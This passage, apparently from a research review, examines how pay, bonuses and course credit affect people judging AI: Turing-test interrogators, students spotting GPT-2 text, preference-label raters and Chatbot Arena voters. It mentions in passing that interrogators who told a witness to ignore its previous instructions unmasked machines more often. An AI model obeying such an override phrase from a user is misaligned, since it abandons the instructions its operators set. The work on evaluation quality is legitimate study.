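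The models' prompts also differed slightly between the groups. The Prolific version included what the study paid, and the student version included the course list. Small changes to a prompt can have surprisingly large effects in Turing tests, but they cannot explain the gap for ELIZA, which had no prompt. That gap was only 9 points and could be due to chance, so it does not show how much the prompts contributed to the gaps for the other systems.

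Age is another possible explanation, since the students were 21 on average and the Prolific workers 39. Older interrogators were less accurate in the earlier paid test, but Jones and Bergen found no significant effect of age in either group of the three-party test or in the 15-minute version. The result for the students means little because they were nearly all the same age. The Prolific workers' ages varied much more, so a large effect of age would probably have shown up among them.

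With so much else differing between the groups, their verdicts give no usable estimate of how money compares with course credit.

### The volunteer test and the earlier paid test

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a two-party test on a public website and recruited players through social media. An interrogator talked to one witness and judged whether the witness was a person or a machine. The 1,979 players completed 6,845 games without pay or any other incentive.

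The researchers removed 2,104 games played by interrogators whose previous three games had all been against machines, often because no other people were online. Users had said that such runs made them expect another machine. The researchers also removed 11 games in which the interrogator knew the witness, leaving 4,730 games.

Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, with 500 people from Prolific who each played one round. The pay appears only in GPT-4's instructions, which described a ten-minute task for $2.50, or $15 an hour. The methods mention no bonus for correct verdicts. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 used a lightly revised version of the prompt that had done best with the volunteers.

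| Witness | Volunteers judged it human | Games | Paid workers judged it human | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | 49.7% | 855 | 54% | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 with the same prompt | 14% | 28 | 50% | 101 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 171 | 22% | 100 |
| A real person | 66% | 793 | 67% | 101 |

Volunteers and paid workers gave almost identical verdicts on ELIZA and on real people, but workers judged GPT-3.5 human more than three times as often as volunteers did. Payment may have contributed to that gap, but the two groups judged different versions of GPT-3.5. The paid test used a version that OpenAI released in January 2024, after the volunteer test. The volunteers had also played only 28 games against GPT-3.5 with the prompt compared here.

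That number was small because the website sent more games to machines that had already fooled more people. This was a sensible way to search for a good prompt, but it left little evidence about the machines that did badly early on.

Volunteers could also play as often as they liked, whereas paid workers had only one attempt. Just over half of the volunteers played more than once, and they became more accurate with practice. When Jones and Bergen looked only at volunteers' first games, ELIZA passed as human 15% of the time instead of 22%, though the lower figure comes from just 39 games.

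Some unpaid human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Interrogators who noticed sometimes took the pretence as a sign that they were talking to a person. Jones and Bergen think the lack of incentives may have led them to underestimate how well people do and overestimate the machines. This is plausible, but the paid test doesn't confirm it, since people passed only one percentage point more often there.

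The interrogators' expectations may also have affected their verdicts. Volunteers met a real person in only 17% of the games that the researchers kept, compared with 25% in the paid test. In a two-party test, an interrogator who expects machines can call every witness a machine, but in a three-party test the interrogator has to choose one of the two witnesses as the person. The percentages from the two-party tests are therefore not comparable with those from the three-party test either.

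The conference version of the 2024 paper, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), reports a repeat of the experiment with undergraduates. The students judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time, while the Prolific workers had judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. The model had changed along with the participants, so the difference may have nothing to do with the students. It therefore doesn't show that students are easier to fool than paid workers, which would be the opposite of what the three-party test found.

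### Testing a bonus for correct verdicts

A researcher could test the incentives that Jones and Bergen suggest by promising a randomly chosen half of a group of Prolific interrogators a bonus for each correct verdict. Both halves should face the same pool of witnesses, and no witness should be offered a bonus, so that only the interrogators' reward differs.

Such an experiment would need a little over 500 games in each half to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%. It would need somewhat more if each person played several games, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

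A bonus might not help workers much against the most convincing machines, because people who look for the wrong signs may not improve by looking harder. In the 15-minute test, workers sent nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter games but still identified the person in only 41% of games against GPT-5 with the persona.

A bonus could still help if it led people to change their approach. In the five-minute games, interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Those who did may have been more skilful to begin with. A researcher could test this by teaching both tactics to a random half of each bonus group, which would also show whether money helps more once people know what to do.

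## Extra credit for spotting machine-written text

As far as Jones and Bergen's papers show, participants in their tests earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) offered extra credit to two groups of students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. One group received it for playing a detection game, regardless of score, while the other group's credit depended on their scores.

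### How the game worked

Each round of the game, called RoFT, used a ten-sentence passage from a news article, a presidential speech, a short story or a recipe. A person always wrote the first sentence. The text after a randomly chosen point usually came from a version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In about a tenth of the passages, a person wrote all ten sentences.

Players saw one sentence at a time and said whether a person or a machine had written it. The round ended when they answered "machine" or reached the end of the passage, and the game then revealed who had written each sentence. If b is the position of the first machine-written sentence and g is the position the player picked, the score was

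score = max(5 − (g − b), 0) if g ≥ b, and 0 if g < b

Players earned 5 points for picking the exact sentence, 3 for picking a sentence two places late, and none for picking a human-written sentence. They found the exact sentence in 23.4% of rounds, compared with 10% by chance, and averaged 2.08 points a round, compared with 1.31 for random play.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra credit | 2 points for 30 minutes of play, whatever the score | min(p/250, 2), where p is the student's total game points |
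| Instructions | Basic rules | Detailed guide to spotting generated text |
| Average rounds per student | 46 | 148 |
| Average score per round | 1.97 | 2.13 |
| Average time per sentence | 5.7 seconds | 6.4 seconds |
| Correlation between score and rounds played | −0.05 | 0.53 |

Group B's scores rose with practice, but Group A's did not. The correlations come from the conference paper by Dugan and colleagues. The version they posted online with appendices gives 0.42 for Group B and −0.06 for Group A, which support the same conclusion.

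### What else could explain the improvement

Dugan and colleagues write that people can improve at the task "given proper incentives", but the groups differed in more than the reward. Group B's guide listed the kinds of mistakes that models make, with annotated examples and common pitfalls. The groups were also different sections of the course, so they may have differed in ability or in how much they needed the marks.

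In the exit survey, the best predictor of a student's average score was whether the student had read the guide. This suggests that the guide raised scores rather than the reward, but the evidence is weak because the appendix describes the relationship as very slight. Dugan and colleagues gave the guide only to Group B, so students who had read it probably had that group's score-based reward too, and the reward may have led some of them to read it.

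Group A may have stopped too early to improve. Its students averaged 46 rounds, while the graph of progress runs to 100. In an earlier trial of the game, which was also short, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020, *RoFT*) paid 200 Mechanical Turk workers to complete ten rounds each, with no reward for being right, and saw little or no improvement.

Some of Group B's apparent progress could also have come from easier passages. Students were randomly assigned a genre for their first 50 rounds and could then choose their own. Recipes were the most popular genre, and their machine-written sentences were easier to spot. With the same model and settings, players averaged 2.00 points on recipes, 1.79 on news and 1.65 on stories. A student who switched from stories to recipes after round 50 would probably have scored higher without getting better at detection. The average student in Group A stopped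 before being able to choose.

Group B spent 14% longer on each sentence. They may have been trying harder, but the guide also gave them more to look for. Dugan and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the guide to a random half of each group.

### Earning the credit without reading

Some students found that they could collect points by giving the same answer every time. The main text describes this answer as the last sentence, but according to the appendix, students usually chose the option after it, which meant calling the whole passage human-written.

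Suppose that the machine text is equally likely to begin at any sentence from the second to the tenth, or not to appear at all, and that "all human" counts as picking an eleventh sentence. A student who always gives that answer earns 5 points when the passage really is all human, and 4, 3, 2 or 1 when the machine text begins at the tenth, ninth, eighth or seventh sentence. The average is

(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 1.5 points a round

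Always picking the last sentence, or any other fixed sentence from the sixth onwards, earns the same. Random play earns less because it includes more early guesses, which are less likely to score. Answering "all human" was also attractive because only players who answered "machine" had to give a reason.

Group B needed 500 game points for full credit. A student who clicks "human" nine times a round, at 1.5 points a round, gets there in about 333 rounds. An honest player, at 2.08 points a round, needs 240 rounds but probably more time. If an honest player judges five or six sentences a round at Group B's average speed, 240 rounds take between 2.1 and 2.6 hours. At one or two seconds a click, 333 rounds of clicking "human" take 50 to 100 minutes. Clicking "human" every time is faster than honest play as long as each click takes less than about 2.8 seconds.

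Clicking without reading is even more attractive to students who are bad at the game, because someone who averages 1.3 points by reading carefully would earn more by not reading. Group A's students could also have done this, but they would still have had to play for 30 minutes.

An ordinary attention check might not have caught these students. In the 2020 trial, a tenth of the passages included an instruction to answer "human-written" at every step, and about 25% of workers failed to follow it. A student who always answers "human" would pass that check.

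A better rule would give extra credit for a high average over a fixed number of rounds. If students had to average 1.9 points over 100 rounds, someone who always answered "all human" would succeed only about 1% of the time. A typical honest player would succeed about 80% of the time, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points between that player's rounds. However, honest students with little talent for the game would usually get nothing.

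Dugan and colleagues collected 42,165 annotations, one for each round a student played, and kept 21,646. They removed some to even out how often the machine text began at each position, and others because players had exploited the scoring. They treated any run of five or more identical answers as exploitation and deleted it, but kept the rest of the student's work. This removed 3,694 annotations from 61 of the 241 players, about 18% of all those discarded. Balancing the positions presumably accounts for most of the rest.

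The filter would miss a student who gave a different answer every fifth round. It could also make the learning curve look steeper. Students tended to start repeating answers partway through, so deleting those runs raises the share of later rounds that came from students who were still reading.

### Bonuses for correct detection

Several experiments on detecting machine-written text have paid bonuses for accuracy, but most offered them to everyone.

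Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, showed people pairs of poems and asked which one a human had written. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, used self-descriptions like those on dating and freelancing sites. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used justifications for moral and practical choices. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, used stories, news articles and recipes. They paid no bonus for accuracy, but Dugan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that incentives matter.

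| Experiment | Source of machine text | Reward | Was the bonus varied? | Accuracy (chance = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and Mossink, first study | GPT-2, best poems chosen by the researchers | €0.50 if one randomly chosen answer out of ten was right | No | 50% |
| Köbis and Mossink, second study | GPT-2, best poems or random ones | The same | No | 54% for the best poems, 66% for random ones |
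| Clark and colleagues | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | $1.25 for five texts, no bonus | No | 58% for GPT-2, 50% for GPT-3 |
| Jakesch and colleagues, dating profiles | GPT-3 | $1.40, plus $3 for half the people if they got 9 of 12 right | Yes | 52% with the bonus, no different without it |
| Garcia and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 models | 5 cents for each correct answer | No | 64% and 71% |

These models are years out of date, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. Only Jakesch and colleagues tested the effect of a bonus. With 500 people in each group and 12 profiles per person, their experiment would probably have detected an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

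Participants agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce, because many relied on the same misleading clues rather than simply guessing. For example, they tended to attribute profiles with grammatical mistakes to the AI, although people had written more of those profiles. Trying harder would therefore probably not have made most participants more accurate.

The bonus target was also hard to reach. A person who guesses has a 7% chance of getting at least 9 out of 12 right. Jakesch and colleagues found that nonsensical and repetitive passages were useful clues, and a rule based on other readers' reports of such passages was right 58.8% of the time. Someone that accurate would reach the target about 20% of the time. Learning to use the best clues would therefore have raised a guesser's expected bonus by only about 38 cents, and nobody told participants what those clues were.

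Köbis and Mossink conclude that detecting generated poetry depends on ability, not effort. They did not test this directly, because they had no group without a bonus. Their first study gives the conclusion some support, since people with a bonus scored 50% and people without one could hardly have done much worse. But the researchers paid for only one answer in ten, so each correct answer was worth an average of 5 cents. A larger reward might have had more effect.

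Köbis and Mossink also paid some judges for assessing themselves accurately, which could affect honesty as well as effort. In the first study, judges rated their confidence before seeing any poems, with no reward for accuracy, and their average rating was 62 out of 100. In the second, they estimated afterwards how many of the ten pairs they had judged correctly and earned €0.50 if the number was exact. Their average estimate was 5.99, and their average score was 5.94. Köbis and Mossink attribute this accuracy partly to the reward, but these judges had also just done the task, which would make anyone's estimate more realistic.

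Clark and colleagues varied the training they gave participants. They paid $1.75 to people who first practised on three examples and $2.25 to people who practised on three pairs, to cover the extra reading. Accuracy on GPT-3 text rose from 50% to 55% with the examples and to 53% with the pairs, but only the first gain was statistically significant. Because the better-paid groups also had more training, the comparison can't show whether pay affected accuracy. It is still a reason to suspect that Group B's guide, which also contained annotated examples, contributed to that group's results.

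Accuracy bonuses have also had small effects in related tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters working without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with a bonus and 67.3% without one, not a significant difference. Raters with AI help were slightly less accurate with the bonus, but that difference was not significant either. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering test questions with a chatbot's help, compared a pilot without a bonus to a later one that paid a small bonus for each correct answer. Average accuracy was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, and the conversations were slightly longer.

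The *ChatBench* researchers worried that a bonus would tempt people to look up the answers, but they found little sign of it. In 63 of the 66 cases they examined where someone corrected a wrong answer, the new answer matched the one the chatbot had given.

A bonus for spotting machine-written text also tempts raters to paste the text into an automatic detector. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that one commercial detector, Pangram, caught 98% of machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 2% of human-written ones. A researcher who paid well for correct answers might therefore measure raters' use of detectors rather than their own ability to recognize machine-written text.

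### Experience and feedback

Differences between people can be much larger than any effect of a bonus in these experiments. Russell and colleagues paid nine freelancers $2 for each article they judged, with no bonus for being right and no feedback. The freelancers had to explain each verdict in a paragraph, which made it hard to skip the reading.

The four freelancers who never used language models for writing identified 57% of the GPT-4o articles and mislabeled about half of the human-written ones as generated. The five who often used models for writing identified 93% and mislabeled about 4%. Both groups received the same pay, so pay cannot explain the gap. The size of the gap is less certain because Russell and colleagues first found one person who was outstanding at detection, then recruited four others with similar backgrounds.

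Experience did not always carry over to a new model. One of the five experts caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, while the other four still caught at least 90%. The kind of text may matter too. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates correctly distinguished a model's poems from those of established poets 51% of the time.

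People can also learn from being told the answers. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to pick the human-written text from each of 17 pairs, where the other text was generated by GPT-4o. They told a randomly chosen group the correct answer after each pair. This group became more accurate and better at judging when they were right, while the others made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Jakesch and colleagues had found no benefit from similar feedback, perhaps because 12 short profiles offered too few reliable clues.

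Both groups of Pennsylvania students received this kind of feedback after every round, but only Group B improved. Feedback alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between them. The remaining possible explanations are the reward, the guide, the longer playing time and the switch to easier passages.

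## Bonuses for people who label preferences between model answers

Preference labels have no answer key like the detection game's, so a developer who wants to reward careful raters needs other evidence that they took care.

### Why careless labels are hard to find

Careful raters often prefer different answers, so an unusual choice is weak evidence of carelessness. The finished model also reveals little about individual raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) that developers pool each rater's labels with other people's, and often with machine-generated data, before training. If the model turns out badly, nobody can tell whose labels were at fault.

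Companies usually ask an expert to label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. Suppose a rater judges a share t of pairs with care and tosses a coin for the rest. If a share p of careful people prefer answer A, and the expert's taste is like that of a random careful person, the chance that rater and expert agree is

agreement = ½ × [1 + 4t(p − 0.5)²]

When 90% of careful people prefer answer A, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who always tosses a coin. The expert can tell these two raters apart with a little over 20 pairs, with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other. When only 60% prefer A, the careful rater agrees 52% of the time, and the expert needs about 6,800 pairs.

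Liu and colleagues used four real preference datasets to estimate how many pairs an inspector would have to examine to distinguish a fully careful rater from a somewhat careless one with reasonable confidence. In three of the datasets, the inspector would need 100 to 500 pairs. This figure is optimistic because it assumes the inspector knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer. In the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer pairs were enough.

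A rater might label 1,000 pairs a week, so weekly inspections could require experts to recheck a few hundred pairs per rater. A company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, though it would then need a way to check their work.

### Paying for effort the company cannot see

Three months later the same four researchers and a fifth posted *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, which analyses a bonus for passing a test. The company announces the terms, and the rater then chooses how much care to take. The company cannot observe this level of care, t, so it estimates t from the rater's answers to n golden questions. Every rater receives a base wage, and those whose estimated care reaches a threshold τ also receive a bonus.

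As in the model that Ho and colleagues used for proofreading, the rater weighs the chance of a bonus against the effort of earning it. The rater chooses t to maximize

B × Pr(estimate ≥ τ | t) − E(t)

Here B is what the bonus is worth to the rater, and E(t) is the cost of taking that much care. With enough golden questions, the estimate follows a bell curve around the true value of t, with a standard deviation of s/√n. The rater's best choice then satisfies

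B × √n / (s√(2π)) × exp(−n(t − τ)² / 2s²) = E′(t)

The left side is the benefit of taking slightly more care, and the right side is the extra effort required. The benefit is greatest at the threshold and tiny for a rater far above it, who will almost certainly pass anyway. Such a rater can save effort by taking less care, and will keep doing so until the risk of losing the bonus outweighs the saving. This happens slightly above the threshold, by roughly s√(log n / n).

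Adding golden questions makes the estimate more precise, so the rater can stay closer to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, s is 0.5, the bonus is worth twice as much to the rater as the effort of full care, and that effort rises linearly with t.

| Golden questions | Care the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if care had stayed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.90 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
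| 100 | 0.82 | 0.9% | 0.002% |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.4% | Practically zero |

A company that wants more care can raise the threshold. But raters can still use a more precise test to save effort, so the chance that a good rater misses the bonus falls slowly as the company adds golden questions. The paper proves that when the company sets the terms so that raters choose the level of care it wants, this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts it by a little over half.

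If a rater's care does not change in response to the test and stays a fixed distance above the threshold, the chance of failing shrinks exponentially as the number of golden questions grows. A 1% chance with 100 questions would fall to about one in 100 million with 400. Ordinary statistical reasoning about tests assumes this kind of rater, so a company that relied on it would be far too optimistic about what extra golden questions can achieve.

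Most people dislike risk, so a rater who may miss the bonus through bad luck will want higher pay in return. The company therefore pays more than it would if it could see effort directly. This extra cost shrinks at the same slow rate.

Liu and colleagues show that a company can do better by paying in proportion to the share of monitored answers that pass. The extra cost is then inversely proportional to the number of questions, so four times as many questions reduce it by three quarters. No other contract makes it fall at a faster rate. But proportional pay gives the company less control over how much care raters take, whereas a pass mark sets a minimum.

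These results depend on raters knowing the rules well enough to calculate how careful they need to be. A company could make this harder by keeping the threshold secret, which might also increase effort, as uncertainty about the target did among Ho and colleagues' proofreaders. The rates describe what happens as the number of questions becomes large, so a company cannot use them to calculate how much it will lose with 50 questions.

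### Golden questions for preferences

A golden question, which checks whether raters are making an effort, needs an answer that nearly all careful raters would give. If careful raters would split evenly, a rater's answer can't be used to judge effort. The question also needs to look like an ordinary item, because raters who recognize it can answer it carefully and rush the rest.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes choosing golden questions with a reward model. The company takes the pairs on which the model is most confident, and experts can then remove any that seem doubtful. The researchers tested one reward model on six preference datasets. In most of them, its predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded labels on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

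A weakness of the method is that the pairs on which a reward model is most confident tend to be the easiest, so a rater who skims may still get them right. They are also the pairs a rater could most safely hand to a language model.

The researchers tested their questions on 90 people from Prolific, who each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions. For 45 people, these looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified them as attention checks and gave the answer to select. The researchers offered everyone a base payment of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, probably in pounds, for getting both golden questions right.

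| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones more sharply than the labelled questions did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Out of seven pairs, people who passed the hidden test got about 0.8 more right than people who failed it, compared with about 0.5 for the labelled test. The difference between these two gaps is 4.1 percentage points, and its standard error would be roughly 5 points even if half of each group had failed.

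The labelled questions also sometimes contradicted the general instruction to pick the safer answer. In one pair, a person asked how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad, and the added sentence told raters to select the second answer, which gave advice on doing it. A careful rater could have failed this check by following the general instruction. Some people who failed the labelled test may therefore have been good raters, which would narrow the gap.

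Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment shows which kind of check is better at identifying careful raters, but not whether a bonus makes raters more careful. Testing that would have required a third group with the same hidden questions and no bonus.

Comparing the average accuracy of all 45 people in each group would still give some idea of whether hiding the questions increased effort. People with hidden questions had a reason to take care over all nine pairs, while people with labelled questions could earn the bonus by reading only two. The researchers instead compared the people who passed with the people who failed.

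The other seven pairs had clear answers as well. The researchers chose only pairs where a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%, so that they could measure accuracy. But most preferences in the dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, are close to an even split, according to Liu and colleagues. The experiment does not show whether people who pass hidden golden questions also give more thoughtful labels on the closely split pairs that make up most of such a dataset.

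### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues recommend a different kind of check, which they call self-consistency monitoring. The company shows each rater some pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match. This avoids comparing people who have different tastes. If δ is the share of repeated pairs on which even a careful rater in effect guesses the second time, the chance of a match is

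match = ½ × [1 + t(1 − δ)]

When δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater gives matching labels 95% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. A company would need about 110 repeated pairs to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. If δ were 0.2, it would need about 200 pairs.

A more informative check also makes a bonus work better, because good raters are less likely to lose it through bad luck. Liu and colleagues measure the information in each monitored answer by

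I = c² / (1 − c²t²)

where c is 1 − δ for repeated pairs. For expert review, c measures how strongly the rater's and the expert's preferences line up. Suppose fully careful raters match themselves 99% of the time and an expert 60% of the time, so that c is 0.98 for repeats and 0.2 for expert review. If the company wants t to be 0.8, one repeated pair is worth about 60 pairs checked by an expert.

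Liu and colleagues compare repeated pairs only with expert review, but the same reasoning applies to golden questions. If fully careful raters get 95% of golden questions right, raters who take care over 80% of pairs will get 86% right. These figures match those for repeated pairs with δ at 0.1, so the company again needs about 110 golden questions.

For a rater who labels 1,000 pairs a week, either method adds about 11% to the number of labels the company pays for. Someone also has to select and verify the golden questions, which is a modest expense if many raters share one set. To prepare 110 questions for 50 raters, an expert has to check 110 pairs, whereas reviewing even 100 pairs from each rater would mean checking 5,000. But the more raters see the same questions, the easier it is for them to compare notes and identify the golden ones.

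| Method | Extra labels from each rater | Expert work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | Hundreds of pairs for each rater | Honest disagreement looks like carelessness |
| Golden questions | One for each question | One set, which raters can share | Easy questions miss subtler carelessness, and raters may learn to recognize them |
| Repeated pairs | One for each repeat | None | A rater can be consistent without reading |

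Repeated pairs have a serious weakness as a basis for bonuses, because a rater who always picks the longer answer would score higher for consistency than a careful rater who sometimes changes their mind. Golden questions, which have known correct answers, would expose the length rule if the shorter answer were correct half the time, since that rater would get only 50% right. A company could reasonably use repeated pairs along with a few golden questions to catch raters who follow a simple rule.

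The other doubt is whether Liu and colleagues make realistic assumptions about δ. In their comparison, they assume a range of values for it and treat it as the same for every pair. Whether this is realistic depends on why people disagree about close pairs. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, each careful rater will answer the same way twice and δ will be near zero. If every rater is torn and would choose A 60% of the time, two independent answers from the same careful rater will match only 52% of the time. In that case, repeating the pair is no more informative than asking an expert.

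Real raters are probably somewhere in between. Even LabintheWild's unpaid volunteers often changed their ratings when they saw the same websites again. A developer could estimate δ by having a small group of well-supervised raters label the same pairs twice, about a week apart so that they don't just repeat answers they remember.

### Pay and conditions in commercial rating work

Most public evidence about contracted raters consists of advertised pay rates and workers' testimony. This evidence describes the terms of chatbot rating work, but it can't be used to tell whether better terms would make the ratings more accurate.

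Advertised pay is now much higher than it was on Mechanical Turk. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median of $50 an hour, based on 3,262 advertised rates across 49 platforms. These jobs include coding and writing as well as rating. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, found that for a typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour.

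Workers may earn much less per hour than the advertised rate, because many platforms do not pay for training or waiting time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, an advertised rate of $10 an hour works out to about $6.50. The study covered platform work in general, so the unpaid share may be different for people who rate chatbots.

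Other accounts are less favourable than the job listings, including Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists complaints including low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards of evaluation.

The last two complaints are directly relevant to bonuses. Laux and colleagues' experiment suggested that unclear standards limit what extra effort can achieve, and a rater who has too little time to read both answers cannot earn a bonus by trying harder. In the contract model, a tight time limit makes additional care very difficult or impossible. Relaxing the limit might therefore improve labels more than a bonus would, but we cannot tell from workers' complaints how large the effect is.

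The work can be unpredictable. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a former journalist, referred to by the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that supplies training data. An advertisement had promised at least $45 an hour. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project, writing questions and standards for good answers, was paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled.

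Mercor then offered her a job rating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She rated how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. The introductory meeting was scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening. She was afraid that this project would also disappear, so she worked until she had to sleep.

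Ratings made under these conditions may well have got worse as the night went on. A bonus for quality might have little effect on someone in her position, because the risk of losing the work altogether gives her a stronger reason to finish as many items as possible. But this is speculation from one person's account, and the article does not report how accurate her ratings were.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the rating platform Outlier, and who complained about people who tried to cheat the system and then objected when they lost their access and pay. This is some evidence that cheating happens and that the platform catches some of it, but it doesn't show how common either is.

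Quality also depends on whether raters understand what they are judging, and a bonus is unlikely to make up for missing expertise. Google's contractor GlobalLogic used to tell raters to skip prompts that required knowledge they lacked, such as coding or maths. In 2024 Android Authority raised concerns about a change to this rule.

Information about pay can be hard to collect. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint alleging that raters working on Google's AI had been illegally silenced about their pay. One of them said that GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay, benefits and working conditions.

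Researchers cannot learn the effect of pay by comparing platforms that advertise $24 an hour with those that advertise $300, because selection effects are likely to be large. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and people with full-time jobs who rate chatbots in their spare time.

A large supplier could measure the effects of pay and time limits fairly easily by randomly assigning raters on one project to different terms and comparing their accuracy on hidden golden questions. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 86% to 90% would take about 1,400 golden answers per group, or 70 raters answering 20 questions each, and somewhat more if some raters are consistently better than others. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week.

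## Unpaid public votes on chatbot answers

The best-known chatbot ranking, Chatbot Arena, is based on unpaid votes. University researchers launched the website in 2023, and anyone can use it to compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

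### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled A and B. The visitor reads them, continues the conversation if they wish, and then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the verdict, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

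In return, visitors can use leading models for free. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe this as a way to encourage participation, and Arena still offers it. The only reward for the vote itself is learning which models wrote the answers. Any vote reveals the names, so a visitor who is only curious about them can vote without reading the answers.

Chiang and colleagues, who founded the site, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a strength ξ and assumes that

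P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never paired, through the opponents they share. Leaderboards usually show the strengths on the Elo scale, also used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model.

Leads at the top of the rankings are small. 科技迷M reported that in late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, and the tenth model had 1,501. At those scores, Carbon would beat Argon in about 51% of decided votes and the tenth model in about 54%. Reliably detecting Carbon's lead over Argon would take roughly 26,000 votes in direct contests between the two.

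### Checking the votes against experts

In 2024 Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge 160 randomly chosen contests between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. These experts did not know which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest.

| People compared | Agreement, Llama contests | Expected from win rates alone | Agreement, GPT-3.5 contests | Expected from win rates alone |
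|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and first expert | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Users and second expert | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because GPT-4 Turbo usually won regardless of who was judging. Users preferred it to Llama 81% of the time, and the experts did so 89% and 87% of the time. Two people choosing at random, but favoring GPT-4 Turbo at those rates, would agree in about three quarters of the contests. The "expected" columns give this chance agreement for each pair of judges, ignoring ties. In the Llama contests, users agreed with the first expert no more often than expected by chance.

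The overall result was more reliable than the individual votes, since users and experts all favoured GPT-4 Turbo by a wide margin. If careful users would have produced the same win rates as the experts, the users' lower rates are consistent with roughly 18% to 27% of them voting at random. That estimate is rough because the samples were small. Users who read every word but didn't check the facts could also have produced the gap.

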